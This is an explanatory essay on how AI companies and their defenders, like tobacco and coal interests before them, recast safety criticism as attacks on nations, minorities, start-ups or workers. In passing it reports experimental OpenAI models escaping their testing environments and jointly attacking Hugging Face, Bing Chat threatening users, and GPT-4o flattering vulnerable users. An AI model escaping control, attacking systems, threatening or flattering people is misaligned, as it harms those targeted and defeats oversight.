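# How AI companies and their defenders recast safety criticism as an attack on communities, workers or nations

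## What it means to answer a safety criticism with a claim about identity

A safety criticism is a claim that a product, company or industry causes harm or risks causing it, or a proposal to regulate the industry for that reason. The product's maker, or someone defending it, may reply that the critic is hostile to a group of people, such as smokers, mothers, coal towns, start-up founders or the nation. This reply is an identity-based deflection when it replaces an answer about the harm. Cigarette and fossil fuel companies and their allies relied on such deflections for decades, and they have become a regular part of the argument over artificial intelligence.

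In communication research, such a reply is a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects stand out and so suggests who is to blame and what should be done. Framing is not dishonest in itself, since nobody can present every aspect of an issue at once. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, treats frames as resources that speakers use because they convey a lot of meaning in few words. Someone tired of hearing about biased or dangerous algorithms can say that a computer is only as biased as its data, or that the danger is a Silicon Valley marketing ploy. Either remark may be true in a given case, but it can end the conversation before anyone has checked.

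### An exchange from September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI echoed him. Worry had been growing for weeks, since OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. The following Monday President Donald Trump responded in six social media posts. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, said that the United States must not lose an AI race with China, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and called their opponents "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

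The exchange has four steps, which also recur in much older disputes. The first is a claim about harm. According to Johnston (2026) in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Amodei and the others wanted some way to pace AI development, so that models would not spiral out of control once AI begins to develop itself. People can examine a claim like that by asking how the OpenAI models got out, whether it could happen again, and what a slower pace would prevent.

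An identity claim recasts criticism of a company as an attack on a group. Amodei had asked companies, including his own, to slow down. Trump's reply presented America as the party under threat, about to lose a race. There were precedents in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), speakers tied the technology so closely to American enterprise and democracy that they left little room for criticism.

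Defenders then attribute a hostile motive to the critic. Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and asked why AI firms would want regulation that would bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump casting the warnings as a plot to sabotage both America and his own legacy.

When people answer a safety criticism with a claim about identity, the argument turns to loyalty. During the dispute over Hugging Face, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and some of its members helped shape and fund the field of AI safety. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, who traced the push for AI safety to "a deep-rooted ideology that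 is pretty dystopian". By then people were arguing mostly about who loves America and very little about Hugging Face.

Like most real replies, Trump's does not rely only on a claim about identity. He also addressed the harm, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over." That denial is an answer of a kind, though he supported it mainly by comparison with the Russia investigation and with climate change, which he calls a scam. The roles also differ from the textbook case, in which a company deflects an outsider's complaint. Here a head of state is deflecting, and the critic he singles out runs an AI company.

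### A cost, a betrayal and a paymaster

Within the same few days, Trump warned about China and talked of traitors, and his allies complained about effective altruist money. These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each, but a listener could easily take them for one charge.

The warning about China is a trade-off argument, which claims that a rule would disadvantage a group. It can be tested against evidence about how large the American lead is, how many months of it a given rule would use up, and whether Chinese companies would slow down as well. Domestic versions are easier to check. Companies often warn, as *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes, that the cost of compliance will drive AI development to more permissive places, and after a rule takes effect anybody can count the firms that leave. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin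 Newsom, that they feared for "the innovation economy of California" if he signed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. Newsom vetoed it, as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recounts, so the fear was never tested. Legislatures ought to hear trade-off arguments even if some prove wrong or inflated, because such arguments can acknowledge the harm a rule addresses and weigh it against the rule's drawbacks.

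Calling critics "traitors" is a loyalty accusation, a claim that they are hostile to a group or work for its enemies. Working for an enemy tends to leave evidence, such as payments, instructions and contacts. Hostility is harder to establish. Probably the most useful check is whether the critic raises the same objection when a different company sells the product, or when a different group would bear the cost of the rule. "Treasonists" on its own names no act, so no document could prove or disprove it. Even proof of disloyalty would not settle whether the safety criticism is correct, since a foreign agent can be right about lung cancer.

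David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who advises Trump on AI, argues that organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Grant databases and election filings can show who paid whom, and they partly support his claim. Groups linked to the movement have funded AI safety for years, Scribner reports. But one of them, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which does not fit easily with the idea of a lobby trying to hold the industry back.

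Funding claims deserve an answer, because funding and findings are correlated. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. In that analysis, 95.1% of studies by researchers with no financial conflict of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by the tobacco industry. That is a strong reason to check funded studies carefully, but someone still has to check them. Companies also raise funding claims when it suits them. Google once questioned Campaign for Accountability's work on the ground that Oracle, a competitor, paid for it.

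Some commentators say that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, or to win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026) sides with the people giving the warnings, but he tests this claim in the right way in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. If the warnings were a sales device, people with nothing to sell should not share them. Yet in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Amodei was already debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. This is good evidence that the companies did not make the worry up. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that a sincere warning can also be good for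 business, and the survey does not show how likely these outcomes are.

### Who speaks, and who criticises

People who write about "the industry" in these disputes lump together speakers who make different arguments. Companies mostly talk about competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google on a "global AI competition" whose outcome government policy will decide. Investors add that regulation protects established firms. In *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) finds that belief, along with the fear of helping China, in the network that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z fund. Officials talked of treason in September. Commentators suggested a plot. Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

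An industry's defenders are the investors, trade groups, officials and commentators who speak for it but are not its companies. Some cases are awkward, such as Sacks, who is both a presidential adviser and a broadcaster. Companies also recruit outside groups to argue the companies' case as if it were the groups' own, a practice called constituency building, so a smokers' rights group may be a defender, people with a real complaint, or both.

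Johnston investigated who was behind the September attacks on safety advocates. He collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to a16z or to political groups that the industry funds. Others, including some of the heaviest posters, had no known tie to the industry, and a few were people on the left who think fears about AI are company hype. Johnston campaigns on AI safety. He chose accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of sceptics have industry ties. He also concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve the same scepticism.

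The critics are not a uniform group either, and they disagree with one another. They include safety researchers and former employees who fear loss of control; people who live near data centres and oppose them, whose side won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026 by Gage's count; and teachers' unions, which fund campaigns against candidates friendly to the industry. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe obscures strained power grids, depleted water and exploited labour, and hands authority to industry insiders. The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint. Critics who say that other critics serve the industry are making a claim about motive or effect, which needs evidence as much as Sacks's claims do.

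AI companies and their executives have taken both sides in the dispute over regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on the most advanced developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs on the other side, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed pacing. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Positions also change. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but within fifteen months, according to the AI Now Institute, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, then told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

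### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Researchers use the tobacco industry as a comparison because lawsuits made the companies' files public. In 1954, with sales falling after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer, cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, professed a deep concern for people's health, and set up a committee to fund research. The files later revealed the committee's purpose. Company lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged the danger of smoking and sought research that blamed lung cancer on other causes, including keeping pet birds. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this history with large technology companies' funding of universities. Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer scientists at four leading universities who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 whose funding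 they could trace, 19 had taken money directly from such companies; they could not determine the funding of another 16. They do not claim that the companies set out to buy influence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the fights over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each fight, industry interests promoted biased science and insisted there was too little evidence to act on. The paper prints statements from different industries with the subject blacked out and invites the reader to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, arguing against climate measures, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The 2024 letter to Newsom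 allowed that the risks of AI might justify precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". The similarity is in the wording. People also ask for more evidence when it really is thin, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who does so as one camp.

"Deny and delay" is related to identity-based deflection but differs from it, because a speaker who says the harm is unproven is still talking about the harm. Name-calling is a closer match. Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues (2024), in *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food*, reviewed 64 sources, half of which reported public attacks on the reputation of researchers or campaigners. The attackers called them "extremists", "nazis" and "health jihadists", or accused those who promoted breastfeeding of limiting mothers' freedom of choice. In 23 of those 32 sources,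 the attackers were third parties with links to the industry. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected the insults then used against people worried about AI, including "luddite", "technophobic", "paranoid" and a "Frankenstein complex". Those mostly mock a critic's courage or understanding, whereas "traitor", like "nazi", makes the critic an enemy of the group. Some of the change may come from the setting, since Yampolskiy drew largely on published debate and Trump was posting on his own network.

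*INDRA* (2026), which presents a search tool for industry archives, reports that the phrase "climate science" never appears in about 1,800 fossil fuel industry magazines. In a 1992 Exxon magazine, "safety" meant gloves, goggles and hard hats. Few people would expect a staff magazine to dwell on its publisher's liabilities, so the omission proves little about what managers knew. But it does show that a company can talk about safety for years without mentioning the harm its critics have in mind.

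Less is known about the harms of AI than was known about those of tobacco and oil. Cigarette makers privately accepted the findings on lung cancer while publicly casting doubt on them, and Yampolskiy says the oil companies also knew better. Much of the alarm about AI concerns systems that nobody has built. Yampolskiy is among the more worried writers on the subject, yet he reserves the word "denial" for people who dismiss risks from existing systems. He calls doubt about future superintelligence "scepticism", because the evidence is weaker and no one can test a machine that does not exist. Since he wrote that in 2021, part of the dispute has shifted from forecasts to an actual event, the attack on Hugging Face.

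The other difference is that AI companies have given some of the warnings themselves. Tobacco companies paid to cast doubt on the evidence against them, whereas Amodei published his fears and OpenAI itself reported its escaped models. This openness has limits. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly draws a narrow lesson from tobacco, that policy should make companies' internal risk assessments and research findings visible before people have to sue for them.

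Abdalla and Abdalla call their own tobacco analogy "polarizing and imperfect". They note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is far easier to point to than damage from an algorithm. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, because academics who heard the argument without the comparison could not see how company money might sway research. The analogy is therefore a frame too, and a critic who calls an AI company the new Philip Morris still has to say what harm it does.

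## Speaking for customers and minority groups

A cigarette company that objects to a smoking rule is obviously protecting its sales. The same objection sounds different coming from a smoker, a bar owner or a civil rights leader, because the rule then appears to harm them. In 1989, Philip Morris staff fighting restrictions on second-hand smoke wrote that they would speak sometimes as the company, sometimes as scientists or businessmen, and finally "we will need to speak as the smoker". *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), which tries to classify all of the industry's lobbying, quotes the document.

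Ulucanlar's team took 65 papers from two earlier systematic reviews, one of research on how tobacco companies fought taxes and one on how they fought marketing rules. Ulucanlar broke each paper into small units, labelled each unit as an argument or an action, and grouped the labels into categories, which the team revised as more papers came in. In their model, companies tell a story about a future, the "dystopia", in which the proposed rule has failed and has damaged the economy and society. Companies then use coalitions, commissioned research and direct lobbying to make the story believable, and sometimes lawsuits and smuggling too.

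In the scheme, an economist typically warns of lost jobs, a police officer warns of smuggling, and an ethicist says the policy is unfair to smokers. The unfairness argument appeared in 14 of the papers, and the argument that tobacco taxes fall hardest on the poor appeared in 15. Smokers appear in such arguments as a "punished" minority whose civil rights are in danger, and the discussion moves away from disease.

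Most of the papers concern rich countries, and some describe events of the 1970s. The researchers also assumed that corporate interests and public health conflict, so they did not try to measure how often a company's argument was right. Some of the arguments were right. For example, a cigarette tax does take a larger share of a poor smoker's income than of a rich smoker's.

### Finding a constituency, or making one

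Ulucanlar and her co-authors classify the groups that tobacco companies recruit by their ties to the industry. Growers and wholesalers have a common interest with the manufacturers because they live off the same sales. Restaurants, bars and petrol stations are separate businesses, but they have an extended common interest because someone can argue, with varying justification, that their takings depend on smokers. Groups with no business stake in tobacco have a grafted interest, which links them to the industry through a value such as freedom or fairness. The companies supported women's groups through campaigns against domestic violence, and ethnic minority organisations through equality and social justice. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted more than 50 of these grafted coalitions. Companies usually offered money, but they also worked with the groups on joint projects, which made their help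 "impossible to replace with money alone".

When no suitable group existed, tobacco companies could set up a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent although an industry created it or pays it to argue the industry's case. The review identified at least 15 of them. Companies also tried to divide groups that might turn against them. They feared that women would come to be seen as victims of smoking and would support tobacco control, so they courted women's organisations to "neutralize that threat". The companies only needed these organisations to stay neutral.

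Smokers' rights groups fall somewhere between recruiting real supporters and inventing them. In 1987 R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, planned a "Partisan Movement". According to SourceWatch's *Building a Public Constituency*, it hoped "to foster the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America" and to organise, train and equip smokers in all fifty states to oppose smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* describes the introductory meeting that started one local group. The organisers never mentioned the health effects of smoking or the rights of non-smokers, and they asked the audience to sign up for the next monthly meeting. R.J. Reynolds supplied a telephone hotline, a guide to political action and a newsletter with alerts about pending restrictions. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body,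 added a "Passport to Smokers' Rights" with draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials.

As far as anyone knows, the people who signed the postcards were mostly real smokers, who had an obvious reason to dislike a cigarette tax. But a legislator with a pile of them could not tell how many senders would have written without the postcards. Gannon and colleagues count smokers' rights groups among the industry's front groups, mainly because companies could mobilise them at short notice while hiding or playing down the connection.

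In 2014 the British group Forest, which the tobacco industry supports, extended the argument to other products. It launched a campaign called Action on Consumer Choice and invited the alcohol and fast-food industries to join. Its director, Simon Clark, warned that drinkers and lovers of fast food would be the next targets if smokers' freedoms were not respected, as Torjesen (2014) reported in *Tobacco industry lobbyists adopt new aggressive tactics*. Burgers and cigarettes do very different amounts of harm, so Clark's appeal works only if the audience thinks about the customers whom campaigners are supposedly bossing about and ignores the products themselves.

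### Smokers as a disabled minority

By 1985, 15% of American companies allowed or required managers to prefer job applicants who did not smoke. Health insurers were charging more for smokers, and the evidence on second-hand smoke was growing. Tobacco companies wanted to stop the practice, and one way to do so was to appeal to civil liberties. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) regarded smoking after hours as a private matter. In a letter quoted in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*, an ACLU official wrote that Philip Morris had granted the organisation $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 for its work on workplace liberty, and that the two had worked closely on particular bills.

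The Tobacco Institute saw another opportunity in the Americans with Disabilities Act, which Congress was drafting to outlaw discrimination against disabled people. If the Act covered smokers, an employer who refused to hire them would be breaking civil rights law. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* (van der Eijk and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs the campaign from 54 documents in the industry's archives and from congressional records.

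The companies still denied in public that nicotine was addictive, so they could hardly claim that addiction disabled their customers. The Institute's lawyers instead relied on the part of the Act's definition of disability that covers a person whom others *regard* as impaired. Someone with HIV and no symptoms, for example, may be able to work and still need protection from an employer who thinks otherwise. Under this theory, smokers had a "perceived" disability because others believed they were addicts, and the industry could argue this without agreeing that they were.

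Senator William Armstrong amended the Senate bill to exclude all disorders of psychoactive substance use, which would have left out smokers. The House version excluded only disorders resulting from the current use of illegal drugs. A plan in the Institute's files credited the narrower exclusion largely to "our cooperative efforts with civil rights groups". In March 1990 Congressman Bob Whittaker proposed report language saying that nicotine addiction alone would not make anyone disabled under the Act. Michael Forscey, a lawyer working for the Institute, called it "a big hurdle" and planned for Thomas Bliley, a congressman friendly to the industry, to negotiate a substitute. The Act that President George H. W. Bush signed that July excludes current users of illegal drugs and does not mention smokers. Its section on state and local law closely follows Bliley's wording.

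van der Eijk and Glantz conclude that the Institute made the Act ambiguous. The documents leave little doubt that it tried. They are weaker evidence that it caused the result, because lobbyists have every reason to tell their paymasters that a favourable clause was their doing.

Tobacco money reached groups that had a part in the law. Philip Morris gave the ACLU more than $1 million between 1987 and 1993, some of it for work on smokers' employment rights. The Institute gave the Paralyzed Veterans of America $10,000 in 1989 to oppose smoking restrictions, and in 1991 it put $3,000 towards a gala at which the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund celebrated the Act. The archive does not show whether the money changed what any of these groups did, or whether the individuals who worked on the law knew about it. They had good reasons of their own to want a disability rights act. Covering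 smokers did nothing for wheelchair users and was a separate interest attached to their cause.

The Institute's lawyers expected judges to reject the argument, so it took the argument to employers instead. It paid John Fox, an employment lawyer, to explain the new Act in seminars, articles and media tours, and it set aside $200,000 for him in its 1992 plan. He took part in at least 32 seminars, and the surviving seminar material does not mention his work for the industry. In 1990 he reported that the question of smokers had come up "naturally" in three of five briefings, so he could answer it without raising it himself. The Institute also targeted fire departments, many of which hired only non-smokers because the job demands good lungs.

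Courts rejected the claim that smoking is a disability. But Fox told the Institute, which was paying him as a consultant, that a client with more than 70,000 employees had quietly dropped its restriction on hiring smokers. Van der Eijk and Glantz found no better measure of the campaign's effect. If Fox was telling the truth, the argument changed the company's hiring rules even though the Institute's lawyers thought it would lose in court.

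### Menthol

Menthol, a mint compound, cools the throat and makes smoke less harsh. About 85% of Black smokers in the United States use menthol cigarettes, compared with about 30% of white smokers, and Frank, Hughes Halbert and Beard (2026), in *The U.S. Federal Menthol Ban*, trace the gap to marketing. From the mid-twentieth century, tobacco companies advertised menthols in *Ebony* and *Jet*, sponsored Black cultural events and offered discounts in Black neighbourhoods. *Designing a tobacco counter-marketing campaign for African American youth* quotes an industry document that called for the menthol brand KOOL to develop programmes "which ingratiate themselves with the Black community".

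Tobacco companies made donations as well as advertising. More than 60 African American organisations took their money, including the civil rights organisation the NAACP and the National Urban League, according to UCSF's *Secret documents reveal tobacco industry influence African American groups* (2002). Many of them had few other corporate supporters when the donations began. The companies expected something in return. In the 1980s Philip Morris staff kept a list of groups that had given or would give statements supporting the company's position on cigarette taxes, and it included the NAACP and the National Urban League.

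In January 1990 R.J. Reynolds announced that it would test a menthol brand called Uptown in Philadelphia. Black community leaders organised against it, as did Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, who is also Black. The company replied that a letter from Sullivan was paternalistic because it implied that Black customers were less able than others to decide whether to smoke. It cited Benjamin Hooks, the head of the NAACP, who had called similar complaints about advertising "an insidious form of paternalism". Hooks may well have believed this, and his argument has some merit, since adults do resent being told that a billboard controls them. But R.J. Reynolds staff also saw the charge as a tactic. Notes from that year on a possible alliance with brewers list "our critics are elitist and racist" among the themes for a campaign. The company cancelled Uptown within days of the protests.

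Congress banned other flavoured cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, *Into the Ashtray*, 2025). Massachusetts passed its own ban in November 2019, and California followed in 2020. During the California debate, opponents accused the bill of "giving special treatment to the rich, and singling out communities of color" (Tobacco Tactics, *Flavoured and Menthol Tobacco in the US*). That same year, the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to force a national ban. Both sides cited the 85% figure as evidence. A rule on menthol falls mostly on Black smokers, as do the deaths, so the figure alone is not enough to tell which side is defending them.

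*US Food and Drug Administration Action on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (Villanti, Sterling and Rose, 2022) names tobacco companies' recruitment of Black lobbyists and consultants as a significant obstacle to state and local bans. Some of these lobbyists and consultants drew on fears of police brutality, which have a history unrelated to tobacco.

In April 2022 the FDA proposed a federal ban on menthol cigarettes, to be enforced against manufacturers and sellers but not people who smoke. It received 175,000 public comments. Researchers at Rutgers University found that 97% were form letters opposing the rule and only 2% were unique, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Nearly half of the letters used language from campaigns by Altria or Reynolds American, the makers of Marlboro Menthol and Newport. Most of the letters were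 about adult choice, crime, tax revenue and small businesses, and did not discuss health. Most also had no identifying details, so the researchers could not tell how many came from people who believed what they had sent.

The FDA missed its deadline of August 2023 and set another for March 2024. By then President Joe Biden was seeking re-election and needed Black voters, and the White House was holding dozens of meetings about the rule, some with civil rights and police organisations that had taken tobacco money. In April 2024 the administration postponed the ban indefinitely. Xavier Becerra, the health secretary, cited the ban's "historic attention" and an "immense amount of feedback". The African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council sued again and lost. Its co-chair, Phillip Gardiner, told The Examination, "They sent in 250,000 letters and our organization sent in one," referring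 to letters about a companion rule on flavoured cigars.

The letters gave officials a respectable reason to delay the rule, but probably no one can show that they killed it. Steven Balla, who studies regulation at George Washington University, says agencies normally respond to the substance of comments and pay little attention to their number. The election would have made any administration nervous about a rule on which Black voters were divided, even without the postcards.

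The Trump administration withdrew the proposed federal ban on menthol cigarettes on 21 January 2025, its second day in office. Bloomberg Law's *Menthol Cigarette Ban Proposal Nixed by Trump Administration* (2025) reported that Altria's shares rose by as much as 1.9% on the news. In May 2026 Frank and colleagues described progress towards a federal ban as stalled, so menthol cigarettes remain legal except where states and cities have banned them.

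Those who spoke for "communities of color" were speaking for people who disagree about a menthol ban. Frank and colleagues cite two recent opinion studies in which neither supporters nor opponents of a ban had a majority, and some participants feared that it would discriminate against Black people. Another study they cite found high support among the Black, Hispanic and low-income groups that the tobacco industry has targeted. Nearly half of Black menthol smokers say they would try to quit if menthol were banned. More people say they would try to quit than actually do, but about a quarter of menthol smokers did quit in places that have banned menthol.

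### Start-ups, academics and open-source developers

AI's defenders most often put forward small technology firms, which investors at a16z call "Little Tech". Nobody has found an AI company with a 70-year record of courting one ethnic group, and no AI archive comparable to the tobacco files exists.

The main argument against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was that it would hurt small developers. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut down models they controlled, and take reasonable care against catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. a16z campaigned against it as a threat to start-ups and open-source software. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a protest letter with more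 than a hundred start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm small developers, open-source work and academic research. Li could credibly speak for academics, but she had also founded World Labs, a company in which a16z invested.

In its final form the bill covered a model only if training it had taken more than 10^26 computing operations and had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that many operations. A developer who adapted somebody else's covered model came under the bill only after spending more than $10 million on the further training. No university and almost no start-up was spending that much to train models, so the claim was false about whom the bill regulated by the time the legislature voted. It had been less far-fetched in February, when Wiener's first draft had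 no $100 million minimum and covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones. After developers complained, he added the minimum and dropped the threat of perjury charges, which is how a legislator should respond to an argument about trade-offs that has some merit.

The argument that SB 1047 would have harmed small users indirectly is harder to dismiss. Start-ups and universities build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company cannot recall such a model once it is released, yet under the bill it would have kept some responsibility for what others did with copies and cheap modifications. It was reasonable to predict that companies might stop releasing these models, which would have hurt small users even though the bill did not apply to them. The non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI, together with Hugging Face, sent Wiener their own concerns about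 open development. In the terms of the tobacco research, small users share an extended common interest with the companies, like that of a bar owner whose customers smoke. Newsom, however, objected in his veto to the bill's "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which might leave dangerous small ones unregulated, rather than to its effect on small users.

Defenders continued to speak for start-ups after lawmakers made the exemption more explicit. SB 53, the successor bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Collin McCune, who runs a16z's government affairs, acknowledged that parts of it took account of start-ups but said that it risked squeezing them out. The next month David Sacks accused Anthropic of driving a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem",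 without naming a start-up that had been damaged. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump made the more modest complaint that fifty different sets of rules are harder to comply with, particularly for start-ups. That is surely true of rules that apply to start-ups, but whether it is true of laws that exempt them depends on the text of each law.

### Disabled writers and adult users

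The nearest AI parallel to the disability campaign came from NaNoWriMo (National Novel Writing Month), a charity that encouraged people to draft a novel every November. Around the start of September 2024, it published a statement declining to condemn the use of AI in writing. The organisation wrote that condemning AI categorically would ignore "classist and ableist issues surrounding the use of the technology". It said that some writers cannot afford to hire an editor and some have disabilities that make help necessary.

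Many novelists were angry at AI companies for training models on their books without permission and for threatening their income. NaNoWriMo's statement addressed neither complaint and made the complainers sound prejudiced. Disabled and working-class writers were among those who objected most strongly, because they took it to mean that they could not write without a machine. Daniel José Older resigned from the organisation's board of writers, and Ellipsus, a writing platform that opposes generative AI, withdrew its sponsorship. NaNoWriMo then softened the statement and apologised for some of its wording. The organisation closed in 2025, when it was also dealing with money troubles and the effects of an earlier scandal over the moderation of its forums.

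Another sponsor, ProWritingAid, sold editing software with AI features, and critics quickly pointed to the sponsorship. No evidence has emerged that ProWritingAid or any AI company asked for the statement or paid for it. The charity seems to have chosen the language of privilege on its own, perhaps because its staff routinely used it on other subjects. Dictation software and predictive text do help many disabled people to write, and a contest that banned every such tool would exclude some of them. NaNoWriMo could have made that point and also discussed the stolen books.

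AI companies more often speak for their customers as adults than as members of a minority group. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it worse for the many users who had no such problems. He said the company would now relax the limits and allow erotica for verified adults, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults". The wording is close to the "adult choice" of the menthol letters. But Altman also addressed the harm by saying that the company had new tools for reducing serious mental health risks, and people can check whether those tools work.

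Some customers have organised independently against an AI company. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and many described the model as a companion or a support in illness. Critics considered the model dangerously flattering to vulnerable people. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests. The campaign has no known industry funding, and the industry had no obvious reason to fund it, since the protesters wanted to keep a product that its maker was trying to withdraw.

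## Speaking for workers and the places that depend on an industry

Tobacco companies had to look for groups that a smoking rule would hurt. Mining and oil companies already have one, because a rule that closes a mine or an oil field puts people out of work, often in a town with few other employers. When a critic says that coal dust kills, or that burning coal warms the climate, a defender can make the trade-off argument that coal jobs support families.

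Speaking for workers becomes a deflection when a defender assumes that the company and its workers have the same interests, and so treats criticism of the company as contempt for the workers. But miners and mine owners have quarrelled over wages, hours and dust for generations, and companies often cut jobs for reasons unrelated to their critics.

### Coal in West Virginia

Mechanization eliminated most of West Virginia's mining jobs. The state had 117,104 miners in 1948 and 42,557 in 1961, after companies brought in equipment that cut and loaded coal without hand loaders. By 2010 it had 20,225, about a sixth of the 1948 figure. Yet the state produced a record amount of coal in 1997, about 180 million tons, according to Perdue and Pavela (2012), in *Addictive Economies and Coal Dependency*.

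Bell and York (2010) argue in *Community Economic Identity* that as extractive industries employ fewer people, they try to keep their political power by putting more effort into maintaining a "community economic identity". This is the residents' sense that their place depends on the industry and would not be itself without it. Bell and York write in a neo-Marxist tradition that studies how powerful groups win consent through ideas. Their main case is Friends of Coal, which described itself as a volunteer organisation.

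The West Virginia Coal Association, a trade group, started Friends of Coal in 2002. *Friends of Coal circle growing* (Schmidt, 2006) reports how the association's vice president, Dan Miller, described the campaign. Fees from about 200 member companies paid for it, and a public relations firm helped build it. Joining was free. "We just want you to stand up and be counted," Miller said. About 18,000 people had joined, and he thought miners were a minority of them. The association said 16,000 to 17,000 people worked directly for the state's mines, but it estimated that 120,000 West Virginians had family ties to a miner.

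The campaign's advertisements featured Don Nehlen and Bob Pruett, who had coached the football teams of the state's two largest universities. In June 2006 the association agreed to sponsor the games between those teams, which became the Friends of Coal Bowl. Its president, Bill Raney, hoped the game would draw attention to "the proud working people of the coal industry", according to WVU Athletics' *Friends of Coal Bowl* (2006). Raney also said that Friends of Coal had more than 50,000 members, nearly three times the figure in Schmidt's article a month earlier. Before the campaign, many West Virginians had told pollsters they had concerns about the industry. WV Executive's *The Friends of Coal Bowl* describes the sponsorship as "grassroots marketing", a way of building trust in coal as a brand.

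Accounts differ on how openly the industry did this. DeSmog's *Friends of Coal, Friends of Coal Industry* (2008) lists a sponsored race car, television advertisements and frisbees for troops in Iraq, and calls Friends of Coal a "thinly veiled front group" whose website did not disclose the association's role. Miller told Schmidt that the two organisations deliberately had similar logos to link them. Football fans could have found out who was paying, but they had little reason to check.

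Bell and York used field research and content analysis, which sorts messages systematically by theme. They found that Friends of Coal tried to make coal visible throughout daily life and borrowed symbols of manhood that the region already admired. This is good evidence of what the campaign was trying to do, but much weaker evidence that it caused people's loyalty to coal. A family with three generations of miners would probably have felt attached to coal without the campaign. *Where Appalachia Went Right*, a thesis based on four years of ethnographic work, concludes that the support was partly a real grassroots movement and rejects the idea that pro-coal workers simply misunderstood their own interests.

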